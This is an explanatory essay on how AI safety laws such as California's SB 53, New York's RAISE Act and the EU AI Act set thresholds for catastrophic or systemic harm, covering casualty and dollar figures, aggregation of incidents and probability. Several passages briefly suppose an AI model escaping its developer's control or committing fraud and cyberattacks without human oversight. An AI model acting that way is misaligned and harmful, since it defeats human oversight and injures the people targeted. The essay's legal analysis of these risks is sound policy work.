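# How AI statutes define catastrophic harm, and whether harm to a significant part can be a separate trigger

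## What a harm threshold in a statute does

A harm threshold is the kind and amount of harm, or risk of harm, at which a legal duty or power begins. Legislators who write laws for the most capable AI systems often want certain duties to begin only where the possible harm is very large, so they have to define how large.

"Catastrophic" is the usual adjective, but it covers such a wide range of harm that a legislature that wrote only "catastrophic harm" would leave a court to choose the threshold. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reserves the word for risks that affect roughly 10% of the world's population (about 800 million people). *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) uses a six-level severity scale that starts at a single death and reserves "globally catastrophic" for 500 million or more. California's law on catastrophic AI risk sets its threshold at 50 people or $1 billion.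 Both figures fall in the second level of the six-level scale, "tragic", which covers 20 to 700 deaths and $200 million to $7 billion in damage.

### The parts of a threshold clause

The definition of "catastrophic risk" in California's SB 53 of 2025 contains seven separate choices. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an online archive's copy of the act, has the full wording. In outline, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model (one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations) will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to property damage above $1 billion. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight,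 or escapes the control of its developer or user.

The actor is the developer, who can create a catastrophic risk by developing, storing, using or deploying a model, so a model that a company keeps for its own staff counts just as a released one does. Brookings reports in *What is California's AI safety law?* that some observers worry about a "regulatory cliff", where a company avoids duties by keeping its training run just under the computing threshold, or by arranging its business to stay under the revenue threshold that brings extra duties.

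Under the words "materially contribute", the developer need not be the main cause of the harm. If a model supplied the missing step in a recipe for nerve gas, and a group made the gas and killed people with it, the model would have contributed to the deaths. Lawyers would argue over whether it did so "materially", because the act does not define the word. New York's RAISE Act had a tighter test before its amendment. The harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, and the developer's conduct had to be a "substantial factor" in it, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes in *California's SB 53*. Even a loose causal test may be hard to apply where harm is diffuse. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) applied a set of reporting criteria to ten AI incidents and found that, for psychological harm from chatbots, nobody can say at the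 level of one conversation whether the harm would have happened without the AI.

Legislators also choose which kinds of harm count. SB 53 covers death, serious injury, and damage to or loss of property, but excludes falls in the value of shares. An earlier draft, analysed by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, referred instead to "damage to rights in money or property". Different measures can lead to different laws. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that people's appetite for risk may change considerably if they measure quality of life rather than lives lost. Gomez and colleagues describe a cyber breach that affects 10,000 users and causes documented psychological harm, yet falls below both of California's thresholds. They are probably right, though their example assumes that psychological harm is not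 a "serious injury", a term the act doesn't define either.

Once drafters have decided which harms count, they can set the required amount almost anywhere. The same early draft of SB 53 set the casualty threshold at more than 100 people, with the dollar figure already at $1 billion. The final casualty threshold is "more than 50", so an incident with exactly 50 victims does not meet it.

Applying a harm threshold also requires deciding which harms to add together. SB 53 counts harm from "a single incident". The earlier draft counted harm from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (SB 1047 was a predecessor that the governor vetoed). Suppose a model, with no human supervising it, commits the same fraud against four banks over a year and takes $300 million from each. The $1.2 billion total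 exceeds the threshold if the frauds count as one course of conduct, but each fraud falls far below it if they count as separate incidents. Gomez and colleagues regard the missing aggregation rule as a serious gap. One of their examples is the chatbot Grok's image generator, which at its peak produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour, each of moderate severity by itself. European rules for financial firms, by contrast, require a firm to combine related computer incidents that share a root cause.

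Most threshold clauses are vaguest about the required likelihood. The phrase "foreseeable and material", for example, doesn't specify a percentage. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades the safety policies that AI companies publish, partly on whether they state the tolerable risk as a severity multiplied by a probability. One company quantified severe harm, in thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars, but still scored 0% on this criterion, partly because it gave no probability for any of its specific risks. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes going further for misuse, in which a person uses an AI system to do harm. It would set the threshold on expected harm, which is the probability of each outcome times its size, after subtracting the harm that would have happened without AI.

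The two approaches rank risks differently. Take three invented models and their prospects over a year:

| Model | Chance of an incident | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths | Above 50 in one incident? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 10 | 60 | 6 | Yes |
| B | 1 in 2 | 40 | 20 | No |
| C | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 100 | Yes |

Model B has more than three times the expected deaths of model A, but a clause with a floor of 50 does not cover it. Model C has the most expected deaths of the three, and whether the clause covers it depends on whether someone considers a 1 in 10,000 chance "material".

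The legal consequences attached to a harm threshold vary by statute. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and any frontier developer must report certain incidents to the state. A large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish, fails to report, makes false statements or breaks its own plan. The penalty is for those violations, not for any deaths. Before it was amended, the RAISE Act went much further and barred the release of a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The amount of harm a legislature chooses as the threshold should depend on the consequence, because a threshold set too low creates some needless paperwork in a disclosure law but keeps useful products off the market in a ban.

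### Risk clauses and incident clauses

SB 53 has both a risk clause, which concerns harm that may come, and an incident clause, which concerns something that has already happened. The risk clause is the act's definition of catastrophic risk, which developers have to apply using forecasts, before anything goes wrong. The incident clause is its list of "critical safety incidents". Developers must report these within 15 days of discovery, or within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. Three of the four items on the list require actual harm. Legislators narrowed some of them late in the process to events that "actually result in harm", according to the same Assembly committee's *SB 53* (2025).

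An incident clause can be hard to apply, even though counting the dead is simpler than estimating a probability. Gomez and colleagues point out that a company can see its model help someone with a weapon but not see what that person does next. Deaths may also accumulate slowly, so that the fifty-first victim dies long after the event.

One of the incidents that developers must report in California is "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". Because the statute defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 casualties, it is also unclear whether this covers harm below that threshold. Suppose a model posed a real risk of an attack that would kill hundreds, and the attack went ahead but killed twelve. On one reading, the risk materialised, though less severely than it might have, and the developer must report the harm. On the other, the catastrophic risk did not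 materialise because the casualties did not exceed 50.

### Numbers and shares, wholes and parts

An absolute threshold, such as closing a school when 30 pupils have flu, stays the same whatever the size of the group. A threshold set as a share, such as closing when a tenth of pupils have flu, needs a denominator, which is the population or system the fraction is taken from. Under both rules a school of 300 closes at 30 cases, but under the second a school of 1,500 stays open until 150 pupils are ill.

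Some laws use both a share and an absolute number. The European financial rules that Gomez and colleagues describe include a test of more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients. If users and clients are the same people, the share sets the threshold for firms with fewer than a million of them, and the absolute number sets it for the rest. For a firm with five million clients, the threshold is 2%.

Thresholds also differ in how much of a population or system the harm must reach. A whole clause applies only when harm affects or endangers all of it, while a part clause applies when harm affects or endangers a significant part. For example, a whole clause might require a landlord to rehouse tenants if the entire building loses its heating, and a part clause would require it if a significant part of the building does. A part clause doesn't have to set a percentage, but without one somebody will have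 to decide whether two floors out of nine are significant.

### The rule against surplusage, and how a part clause collapses

When a whole clause and a part clause stand side by side, courts will usually assume that each is there for a reason. The assumption is called the rule against surplusage. The Congressional Research Service's *Canons of Construction* (2025) describes it as an instruction to give effect to every clause and word of a statute, so that none is superfluous. Here is a statute, invented for the purpose, that puts the rule under strain:

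> (a) The operator shall warn the state if a fault endangers the town's water supply.
>
> (b) The operator shall warn the state if a fault endangers a significant part of the town's water supply.

Whether line (b) adds anything to line (a) depends on what makes a part significant. Suppose a court decides that a part is significant only if the town's whole supply would fail without it. A fault then endangers the main pumping station, which the town cannot do without. The station is significant, so line (b) applies. But a danger to the station is also a danger to the whole supply, so line (a) already applies. The same is true of any other part that passes the court's test. Under this test, the part clause collapses into the whole clause, meaning that every case that meets the part clause also meets the whole clause and the part clause adds nothing.

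Whether the two lines collapse into one depends on how likely the part's failure is to bring down the whole. Suppose "endangers" means at least a 10% chance of failure, and the fault gives the pumping station a 20% chance of failing. If the station's failure always cuts off the whole town's supply, the town's supply also has at least a 20% chance of failing, and both lines apply. If the station's failure would cut off the whole supply only one time in four, that chance is 5%, and only line (b) applies unless something else endangers the supply. The part clause therefore covers cases that line (a) doesn't, as long as a part can be significant without the whole depending on it. A test based on size would allow this. If a third of the households counted as a significant part, a fault confined to the east side of town could meet (b) without meeting (a).

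Line (a) can also look redundant if the duties are identical, because a fault that endangers the whole supply endangers a significant part of it too. That is easier to excuse than redundancy in (b). A drafter may name the whole supply just to make clear that it is covered, but it is hard to see why anyone would add (b) except to reach cases that (a) misses.

The rule against surplusage is a presumption, and context can defeat it. Leib and Brudney (2020), in *The Belt-and-Suspenders Canon*, argue that judges rely on it far too heavily. They cite a count of about 4,291 judicial uses between 2000 and 2015, compared with 991 for the rule that naming one thing excludes others. They also cite a survey of more than 130 congressional staff members, well over half of whom thought the rule against surplusage should apply to drafting rarely or only sometimes. They say legislatures repeat themselves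 deliberately, either out of caution or to satisfy a group that wants its own words in the bill. That is good reason to doubt an argument that rests on surplusage alone, but it gives less support to a reading under which an entire separate clause never applies to anything.

The reason a clause has no separate effect also matters. Suppose a court keeps the test of size, but the town draws all its water through one pump, so every fault that threatens the east side threatens everyone. Line (b) would add nothing today, but it would as soon as the town built a second pump. The five-justice majority in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Feliciano v. Department of Transportation* (2025), a dispute about military reservists' pay, relied on this distinction as one of several reasons for rejecting a surplusage argument. It reasoned that present facts may change, and that a phrase with little effect under those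 facts still has a meaning. Collapse is the more serious defect because no change in the waterworks would fix it. American courts have met the problem most often in cases under the Endangered Species Act, which protects a species in danger "throughout all or a significant portion of its range".

### Four positions on where the line should come from

Some drafters want fixed numbers of deaths and dollars of damage, as in SB 53, so that everyone knows the threshold in advance. Others would describe severity in words, as the EU's AI Act does, and leave regulators and courts to apply those words to harms that nobody foresaw. A third group would have duties begin with a dangerous event, such as the theft of a model or the loss of control over one, whether or not anyone has been harmed. The remaining option is to set the threshold as a share of a population or system, so that a disaster that ruins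 a small community can count even when its total deaths and damage are small on a national scale.

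## Fixed numbers of deaths and dollars

SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, set a dollar threshold for damage but no number for deaths. The bill, formally the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), defined most forms of "critical harm" as "mass casualties" or at least $500 million in damage. Its definitions section does not define "mass casualties", so a developer would have had to guess whether helping somebody kill 30 people qualified. California's SB 53, New York's amended RAISE Act and a proposed federal law instead specify more than 50 people.

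### The case for a number

The main benefit of a fixed number is what lawyers call fair notice, which means that people should be able to find out what the law requires before they face a penalty under it. SB 53 penalises a developer for materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so the manager who signs such a statement needs to know which risks count as catastrophic. If the threshold were "mass casualties", the manager and the state's attorney general could disagree in good faith about whether an attack that might kill 30 people met it, and a court would have to decide. With "more than 50", they can still disagree about what the model might do, but not about how much harm is enough.

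Employees also need to know what counts as a catastrophic risk, and a fixed number makes that easier to judge. SB 53 protects certain staff from retaliation if they report a danger. According to the September 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, one of the protected grounds is reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety "resulting from a catastrophic risk". An engineer who is thinking of going to the attorney general therefore has to decide, possibly without a lawyer, whether what she has seen is a catastrophic risk.

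Outsiders can also check a number, at least after the event, because hospitals and coroners keep records that the developer doesn't control. When California's legislators told the state's Department of Technology to review which companies SB 53 should regulate, they similarly asked it to aim for definitions that are simple to apply and that parties other than the developer can verify (text in AGORA).

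A fixed number helps less before the event, when people have to forecast how many deaths a model might contribute to. Putting a number in the statute doesn't make that forecast more accurate, but it does give forecasters a common question. Two experts can each estimate the chance that a model contributes to an attack with more than 50 victims, then discuss why their estimates differ. If the statute said "mass casualties" instead, they could end up arguing about what the phrase means.

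Finally, one legislature can copy another's number exactly. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a law firm's client note, reports that the two states now use the same definition of catastrophic risk and that the closer match may make it somewhat easier to comply in several states. A company can assess its model once against one threshold. If both states had written "mass casualties", their courts could have interpreted the phrase differently. The two laws still differ in other ways, such as the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents, which is 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California.

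### What SB 53 counts

SB 53's casualty threshold counts serious injuries as well as deaths. It covers the "death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people", so an attack that kills 49 people and seriously injures two meets it, as does one that seriously injures 51 people and kills nobody. An attack that kills 49 and seriously injures one does not, because the total is only 50. People often shorten the threshold to "50 deaths", and the synopsis of the legislative staff's September analysis also omits injuries, describing catastrophic risks as those that would result in "more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage".

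A company's lawyer would have a weak argument that 49 deaths and two injuries fall short of the threshold because the dead and the injured must be counted separately. Almost anyone who dies in an attack has suffered a serious injury first, so all 51 people would count as injured.

The definition has no provision for combining casualties and damage. An attack that kills 50 people and destroys $999 million of property meets neither test, though most people would think it far worse than an attack that injures 51 people, which meets the casualty test.

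The harm must also come from one of the three kinds of conduct listed in the act: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; an unsupervised cyberattack or crime (murder, assault, extortion or theft); or escape from control.

This list leaves a large gap. If a criminal gang directed a model step by step through a cyberattack that caused $3 billion in damage, three times the threshold, the attack could still fall outside the list. The gang would arguably be supplying the human supervision that takes the attack out of the second category, and software is not on the list of weapons. The July 2025 draft had no such gap, since it covered a model that could "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", with or without a human in charge. The list of conduct can therefore matter more than the choice between 50 and 100 victims, because the number of victims is relevant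 only if the conduct is on the list.

The act excludes some risks that would otherwise qualify, including those from information that the public could already get in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. The condition on the source addresses a problem raised in California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), which pointed out that an exemption for publicly accessible information did not deal with information that another advanced AI had put online. Under SB 53, a company cannot excuse its own chatbot by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same information. The condition is harder to apply when somebody has posted the rival chatbot's answer on a web page.

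The exclusions also cover lawful activity of the federal government, and they cover harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. The last exclusion mostly repeats the causal test in the main definition.

### How the numbers moved

The version of SB 1047 that the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed in the spring of 2024 required mass casualties for the weapons category. For cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and crimes that a model commits by itself, it required at least $500 million of damage. A cyberattack on hospitals that killed 300 patients but did $40 million of damage would not have met that threshold. In June, the Assembly committee's amendments added "mass casualties" to these two categories as an alternative to the dollar figure.

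Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, introduced SB 53 in 2025. By July the new bill had a casualty figure, more than 100 people, and a dollar figure twice that of SB 1047. By September legislators had halved the casualty figure to 50 and left the dollar figure unchanged. The committee's September analysis lists 13 changes that narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns, including cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and dropping independent audits. The list does not include the lower casualty figure, which by itself made the bill broader. Newsom signed the act on 29 September, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025).

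Over the same summer, the drafters also limited the count to a single incident. One attack with 70 victims would not have met the threshold in July but would have met it in September. Three linked attacks with 40 victims each could have qualified in July as a course of conduct with 120 victims, but not in September.

New York went through a similar change a few months later. The New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it, defined critical harm as the death or serious injury of "one hundred or more people", or at least $1 billion in damages. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* explains that the act barred large developers from deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of such harm. The amending bill, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, adopted California's definition, which requires the death or serious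 injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It also removed the ban on deployment, kept duties to publish and report, and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. According to LegiPlex's bill tracker, *New York 2025-2026 Regular Session* (2026), the amending bill was introduced on 8 January 2026 and became law on 27 March. Enforcement begins in January 2027.

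The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a draft US House bill by Representative Jay Obernolte of California, then proposed the same threshold at the federal level: more than 50 people or more than $1 billion from a single incident. The text is dated 22 July 2026, and the spaces for the bill's number and committee are still blank. The draft differs more in the conduct it lists. It adds cyber weapons to the weapons category and covers any assistance "that is not publicly available", where California requires "expert-level" help. These changes would probably make it harder for the gang in the earlier example to fall outside the definition.

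| Text | People killed or seriously injured | Damage | How incidents add up | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, as passed in August 2024 (vetoed) | "Mass casualties" | At least $500 million, adjusted for inflation | Series of cyberattacks counts together | No release if the risk is unreasonable |
| SB 53, July 2025 draft | More than 100 | More than $1 billion | Single incident, scheme or course of conduct | Publish and report |
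| SB 53, as signed in September 2025 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Single incident | Publish and report |
| RAISE Act, as first passed in 2025 | 100 or more | At least $1 billion | No single-incident rule | No deployment if the risk is unreasonable |
| RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Single incident | Publish and report |
| FRONTIER Act, text of July 2026 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Single incident | Publish, report and submit to outside audits |

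### Why 50, and why $1 billion?

None of these legislatures seems to have explained its numbers. The nearest thing to a reason is in the July 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which calls the threshold of 100 high and adds that "only the most dire situations are captured". That description would fit 50 or 500 equally well, so it doesn't explain the choice of 100.

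The thresholds do not appear to come from a common scale of harm. If 100 victims and $1 billion were meant to be equally bad, each victim corresponded to $10 million. When the legislature cut the number of victims to 50 and kept the $1 billion, that figure rose to $20 million. A drafter working from a fixed exchange rate would have changed both thresholds or neither. An "either/or" test doesn't require such a rate, and legislators may not have had one in mind.

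The casualty figure may have fallen because the duties got lighter and a low threshold mattered less, but that explanation fits only about half the record. New York moved from 100 victims to 50 in the same amendment that dropped its ban on deployment, and in California the casualty figure and the maximum penalty both fell over the summer of 2025. The dollar threshold, however, rose as the duties got lighter. SB 1047 banned the release of some models and set its threshold at $500 million, while SB 53 requires only disclosure and reporting and has a threshold of $1 billion. The federal draft keeps the same numbers but makes the duties heavier again, since an outside organisation with a government licence would assess the largest developers.

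A fixed threshold can be defended even though nobody gave a reason for the number. A town that sets a speed limit of 30 miles an hour cannot show that 31 is dangerous, and doesn't need to, because much of the limit's value comes from every driver knowing it. The same argument is a good defense of a threshold of 50 rather than 45. It is a poor defense of 50 rather than 5 or 5,000, because a choice on that scale decides what kind of disaster the law is about.

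The lack of an explanation for the number 50 also makes it harder to review. If a company argues in 2030 that it is too low, or victims of an attack argue that it is too high, legislators will have no original reasoning to test against what has happened since.

### Cliff edges

SB 53 covers a model whose worst plausible misuse would kill 51 people, but not one whose worst plausible misuse would kill 50. Critics of numeric thresholds object that the two cases don't differ enough morally to justify such different treatment.

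They are right about the morality, but forecasts of harm are far too imprecise for the exact threshold to matter much. Somebody who can make enough nerve agent to kill 50 people in a railway station can probably kill 200 in a more crowded one. A team assessing a model for this risk might estimate 10 to 2,000 deaths, a range too wide for the difference between 50 and 51 to matter. The exact threshold matters more when officials count actual victims, although several of the critical safety incidents that California developers must report have no 50-person minimum.

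A vague term such as "mass casualties" would also end up with a threshold, because courts applying it would sooner or later hold that one death toll was enough and another was not. Developers would learn where that threshold was only after someone had crossed it.

A more serious worry is that a known threshold gives companies a reason to settle on an estimate below it, such as "around 40 casualties", if they would rather not treat a model as a catastrophic risk. The assessors may be the company's own employees. SB 53 offers some protection by prohibiting developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk. But the ban doesn't apply to statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances, and an estimate of 40 that should have been 80 will often meet both conditions.

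Legislators could make the cutoff less abrupt by having lighter duties begin at a lower number. SB 53 allows a similar approach when developers decide which capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, since they may use "multiple-tiered thresholds", but the statute's own threshold for harm has only one tier.

### The missing probability

A threshold based on expected deaths would account for probability, which SB 53's definition does not. Even so, the fixed number does better in this comparison than its critics might expect.

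Suppose one model has a 90% chance, over the next year, of contributing to an attack that kills 51 people, and another has a 1% chance of contributing to an attack that kills 10,000. Expected deaths are 45.9 for the first model (0.9 × 51) and 100 for the second (0.01 × 10,000). A law with a threshold of 50 expected deaths would cover the second model but not the first, even though the first is very likely to contribute to a mass killing. SB 53 covers the first, because a 90% chance is "material" on any reasonable reading, and it covers the second if a 1% chance is also material.

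When the chance of harm is much smaller, a company and a regulator could reasonably disagree about whether the risk is material. California's legislators left developers to make the first judgment. Each large developer must publish a framework that describes the thresholds it uses to identify models that could pose a catastrophic risk. This at least lets outsiders compare companies, though a company can describe its thresholds without giving any probabilities.

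The FRONTIER Act would bring in probability more directly. For the largest developers, outside assessors would judge whether risk mitigation is good enough for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the "probability and magnitude" of both. The 50-person floor distorts this comparison. A 50% chance of an attack with 40 victims is not a "catastrophic risk" under the bill, so it would not count against the model. Benefits have no such minimum, so every small convenience to every user could count in the model's favor.

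Drafters could add a second number, such as a 1 in 1,000 chance per year, but none of the laws in the table has one. A good reason to leave it out is that these events are so rare that assessors may be unable to tell 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 10,000 with any confidence. A figure that nobody can apply would look precise and cause many disputes.

### Harm spread over several incidents

If two attacks kill 30 people each, neither exceeds SB 53's threshold of 50 deaths in one incident, even if the same group carried out both with the help of the same model. The July 2025 draft wouldn't have covered them either, because the combined total of 60 is below 100. A law would need both SB 53's lower number and the draft's broader counting rule to cover this case, and California never had the two together.

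SB 53 does not define "incident," although much depends on what the word means. If the group released the same poison in two stations within an hour, a court might well call it one incident. It probably wouldn't if the group waited a week between releases, even though the delay doesn't change how dangerous the model is.

For weapons, the rule may not matter much at the forecasting stage, since a model that can help with an attack on 30 people can usually help with a bigger one. It matters much more for theft. A model that tricks 400,000 people out of $3,000 each has taken $1.2 billion, but each theft is far below the threshold. Automated fraud is likely to follow this pattern, because many small thefts attract less attention than one enormous one. The developer's lawyers would argue that there were 400,000 incidents, and they would have a decent case under the act's wording.

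The best defence of the rule is that a product with hundreds of millions of users will play some part in more than 50 serious injuries a year through unrelated mishaps, just as a popular car or painkiller does. If the law added those injuries together, every successful model would count as a catastrophic risk, and the label would no longer help anyone identify which models to worry about.

That is a good reason not to add up unrelated harm. But the list of conduct already excludes most of it, because bad medical advice is not help with a weapon, an autonomous crime, or an escape from human control. A law can also add up harm from linked incidents without adding up all harm. SB 1047 at one stage counted damage from cyberattacks "in a single incident or over multiple related incidents", and as passed it referred to a "series of cyberattacks". An earlier version of SB 53 used "scheme, or course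 of conduct". California's drafters had workable wording three times, but the version that became law, which New York then copied, has none of it. Lawyers would certainly fight over whether two attacks were "related", but they will also fight over whether two attacks were one incident, so the narrower rule doesn't prevent much litigation.

To cover slow harm, legislators would have to change both SB 53's counting rule and its list of covered conduct. Suppose a faulty model sets the wrong dose for two hospital patients a week and seriously injures 104 of them in a year. A broader counting rule would add these cases up, but the model still wouldn't have done anything on the list. Legislators could make both changes and still use a numeric threshold, as California does now. For example, a statute could apply when the same defect harms more than 50 people within 12 months.

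### Inflation, and who can change the numbers

Inflation lowers the real value of a fixed dollar threshold but doesn't affect a casualty threshold. At 3% inflation, $1 billion in ten years will be worth about $744 million in today's money, and in twenty years about $554 million. The dollar threshold therefore gets easier to meet over time, and the law slowly covers smaller disasters than legislators intended.

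From 2026, SB 1047 would have raised its dollar amounts, including the $500 million figure, each year with California's consumer price index, rounded to the nearest $100. The definitions of catastrophic risk in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act have no similar adjustment, though copying one sentence from SB 1047 would have added it. Legislators could amend these laws often enough that inflation hardly matters, and New York did rewrite its threshold within a year of first passing it, but legislators tend to lose interest in a subject eventually.

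Both SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act provide for regular updates, but only to the definitions of who is regulated. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but not "catastrophic risk". Under the federal bill, an official in the Commerce Department could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending on AI, and would have to review them at least every two years, taking inflation into account. Congress would have to amend the act to change the $1 billion damage figure.

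There is a sensible reason to treat the two sets of numbers differently. Computing power is a proxy for how dangerous a model is, and a threshold based on it goes out of date as developers learn to build more capable models with less computing. A count of fifty deaths measures harm directly and will mean the same in 2040 as it does now. This reasoning supports keeping the casualty figure fixed, but not the dollar figure, which goes out of date just as the revenue threshold does.

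## Severity described in words

The main reason to define severity in words is that nobody can list in advance every disaster a new technology might cause. A threshold written in words also doesn't need an inflation clause. If a statute refers to "serious harm to property", the sum a court regards as serious will rise with prices.

Suppose criminals use a model to corrupt the land registries of several countries. Nobody is hurt and no buildings are damaged, but for months no one can prove who owns what. A statute that measures harm by casualties and property damage might not apply, but one that covers serious effects on public institutions would, even if its drafters had never considered land registries.

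Words can also describe harms to rights, which death counts and dollar losses measure badly. If a faulty model led governments to refuse benefits to 200,000 people because of their ethnicity, most people would call it a grave harm, even if nobody died and the unpaid benefits came to much less than $1 billion.

A verbal threshold such as "serious" harm is also harder to evade because it has no exact cutoff. A company can avoid a threshold of 50 casualties by settling on an estimate just below it. With a verbal threshold, the company can still argue that the harm isn't serious, but it has to defend that judgment instead of pointing to a number.

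### Systemic risk in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act puts its heaviest duties for general-purpose models (which can do many different tasks, like the models behind chatbots) on providers of models with "systemic risk". These providers must assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. The official definition of systemic risk, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, contains no figure for deaths or damage. In outline, the risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale across the value chain, meaning the companies that build products on a model and the customers who use them.

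The act separately defines "risk" as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Probability is therefore part of the EU threshold, whereas SB 53 addresses it only through the word "material". The EU definition doesn't specify how to combine probability and severity, so an assessor has to decide whether a tiny chance of an enormous disaster is worse than a large chance of a moderate one.

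"High-impact capabilities" are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, so the standard rises whenever someone releases a more capable one.

The impact on the market can come from how widely the models are used, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to fundamental rights, public health, safety, public security or "the society as a whole". Only the last item refers to a whole, so a threat to public health in one region could qualify without endangering the entire EU, as long as its effect on the market was significant.

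The term "systemic risk" is older in finance, where it usually has a stricter meaning. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) quotes a much-cited definition by the economists Kaufman and Scott: the risk of breakdowns in an entire system, "as opposed to breakdowns in individual parts or components". The AI Act doesn't require any system to break down, so its use of "systemic" is less strict than a banker might expect.

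*Recital 110* in the act's preamble (Official Journal of the European Union) describes systemic risks that "include, but are not limited to" major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content. The corrupted land registries would easily fit among these.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted as a voluntary guide to complying with the act, gives more detail. Companies that sign it must always assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. They must also search for other systemic risks, and the code suggests areas to consider, ranging from privacy and the environment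 to the concentration of power.

The Code describes severity partly through features of the harm other than its size. A risk is more likely to be systemic if it can materialise faster than people can respond, set off other systemic risks, or cause changes that are hard or impossible to reverse. These features help explain why a self-spreading computer virus might worry a regulator more than a larger one-off theft. But the Code has no scoring system, so two companies could agree on a risk's features and still disagree about whether it is systemic.

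Three of the four specified risks closely resemble the conduct on California's list, and manipulation is the main addition. Hacker and colleagues object that fundamental rights appear among the Code's general types of risk but not among the specified risks, although large-scale discrimination could do comparable damage to society. A company's wider search might still identify discrimination as a systemic risk, but Hacker and colleagues doubt it reliably will. This weakens one of the best arguments for describing severity in words, because although the act's definition covers rights, companies will probably spend most of their effort on the four risks the Code specifies.

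### The dispute over Article 51

Article 3 defines a kind of risk, and Article 51 sets out which models carry the extra duties. A model qualifies under Article 51 if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

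The EU therefore also uses a numerical threshold, but it applies to computing instead of harm. The Commission can still designate a model whose developer stopped training just short of the threshold, so the threshold is harder to exploit than if it were the only test.

Scholars disagree about whether high-impact capabilities are enough for a model to count as systemically risky. On a literal reading of Article 51 they are enough, and the European Commission's *Article 51* page summarizes the rule that way. Hacker and colleagues argue that the model must also pose a systemic risk as Article 3 defines it. Otherwise, they point out, a model with nearly perfect safeguards would qualify just for being very advanced.

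Their reading fits the purpose of the rules better. Article 52 also supports it by letting a provider argue that its model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk despite having high-impact capabilities. The rule against surplusage doesn't help much here, because even if the Article 3 definition played no part in selecting models, as on the literal reading, providers would still need it to know which risks to assess.

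The two sides agree that capabilities matter, which leaves the question of what makes a risk "specific" to them. Hacker and colleagues consider three answers:

- The whole category of risk must be unique to the most advanced models. This would exclude almost everything, since older models can also help with cyberattacks and disinformation.
- The level of risk must be significantly higher in the most advanced models.
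- The risk must come from capabilities that the most advanced models have, even if other models share them. Ordinary text generation would count, so false or discriminatory output could be a systemic risk.

They would prefer something as broad as the last answer but conclude that the law supports the middle one. They rely partly on the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which they read as limiting high-impact capabilities to those particular to the most advanced models.

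The middle answer has the odd result that a risk isn't systemic, however many people it affects, if the newest models are no worse than the old ones. For example, if old and new models alike wrongly reject 5% of loan applications from an ethnic minority, that risk isn't systemic. But if old models give a would-be poisoner a 1 in 1,000 chance of success and the newest ones give a 1 in 100 chance, the extra danger can be systemic because it is specific to advanced models.

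A model can also lose its status when a better one comes out, because it may no longer be among "the most advanced", even though people can still misuse it in the same ways. Hacker and colleagues call this a moving target. They would have the act define systemic risk by the harm alone, then set out separately which developers must address it. Legislators could still exempt small firms for practical reasons, without implying that their models can't cause systemic harm.

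The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter were more worried about covering too many models. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they say they wrote the chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. They warn that hundreds of models may pass the 10^25 threshold within a few years, and ask the Commission to enforce the duties only for risks specific to the frontier. This is compatible with much of what Hacker and colleagues propose, since a broad definition of risk can be applied to a small number of companies.

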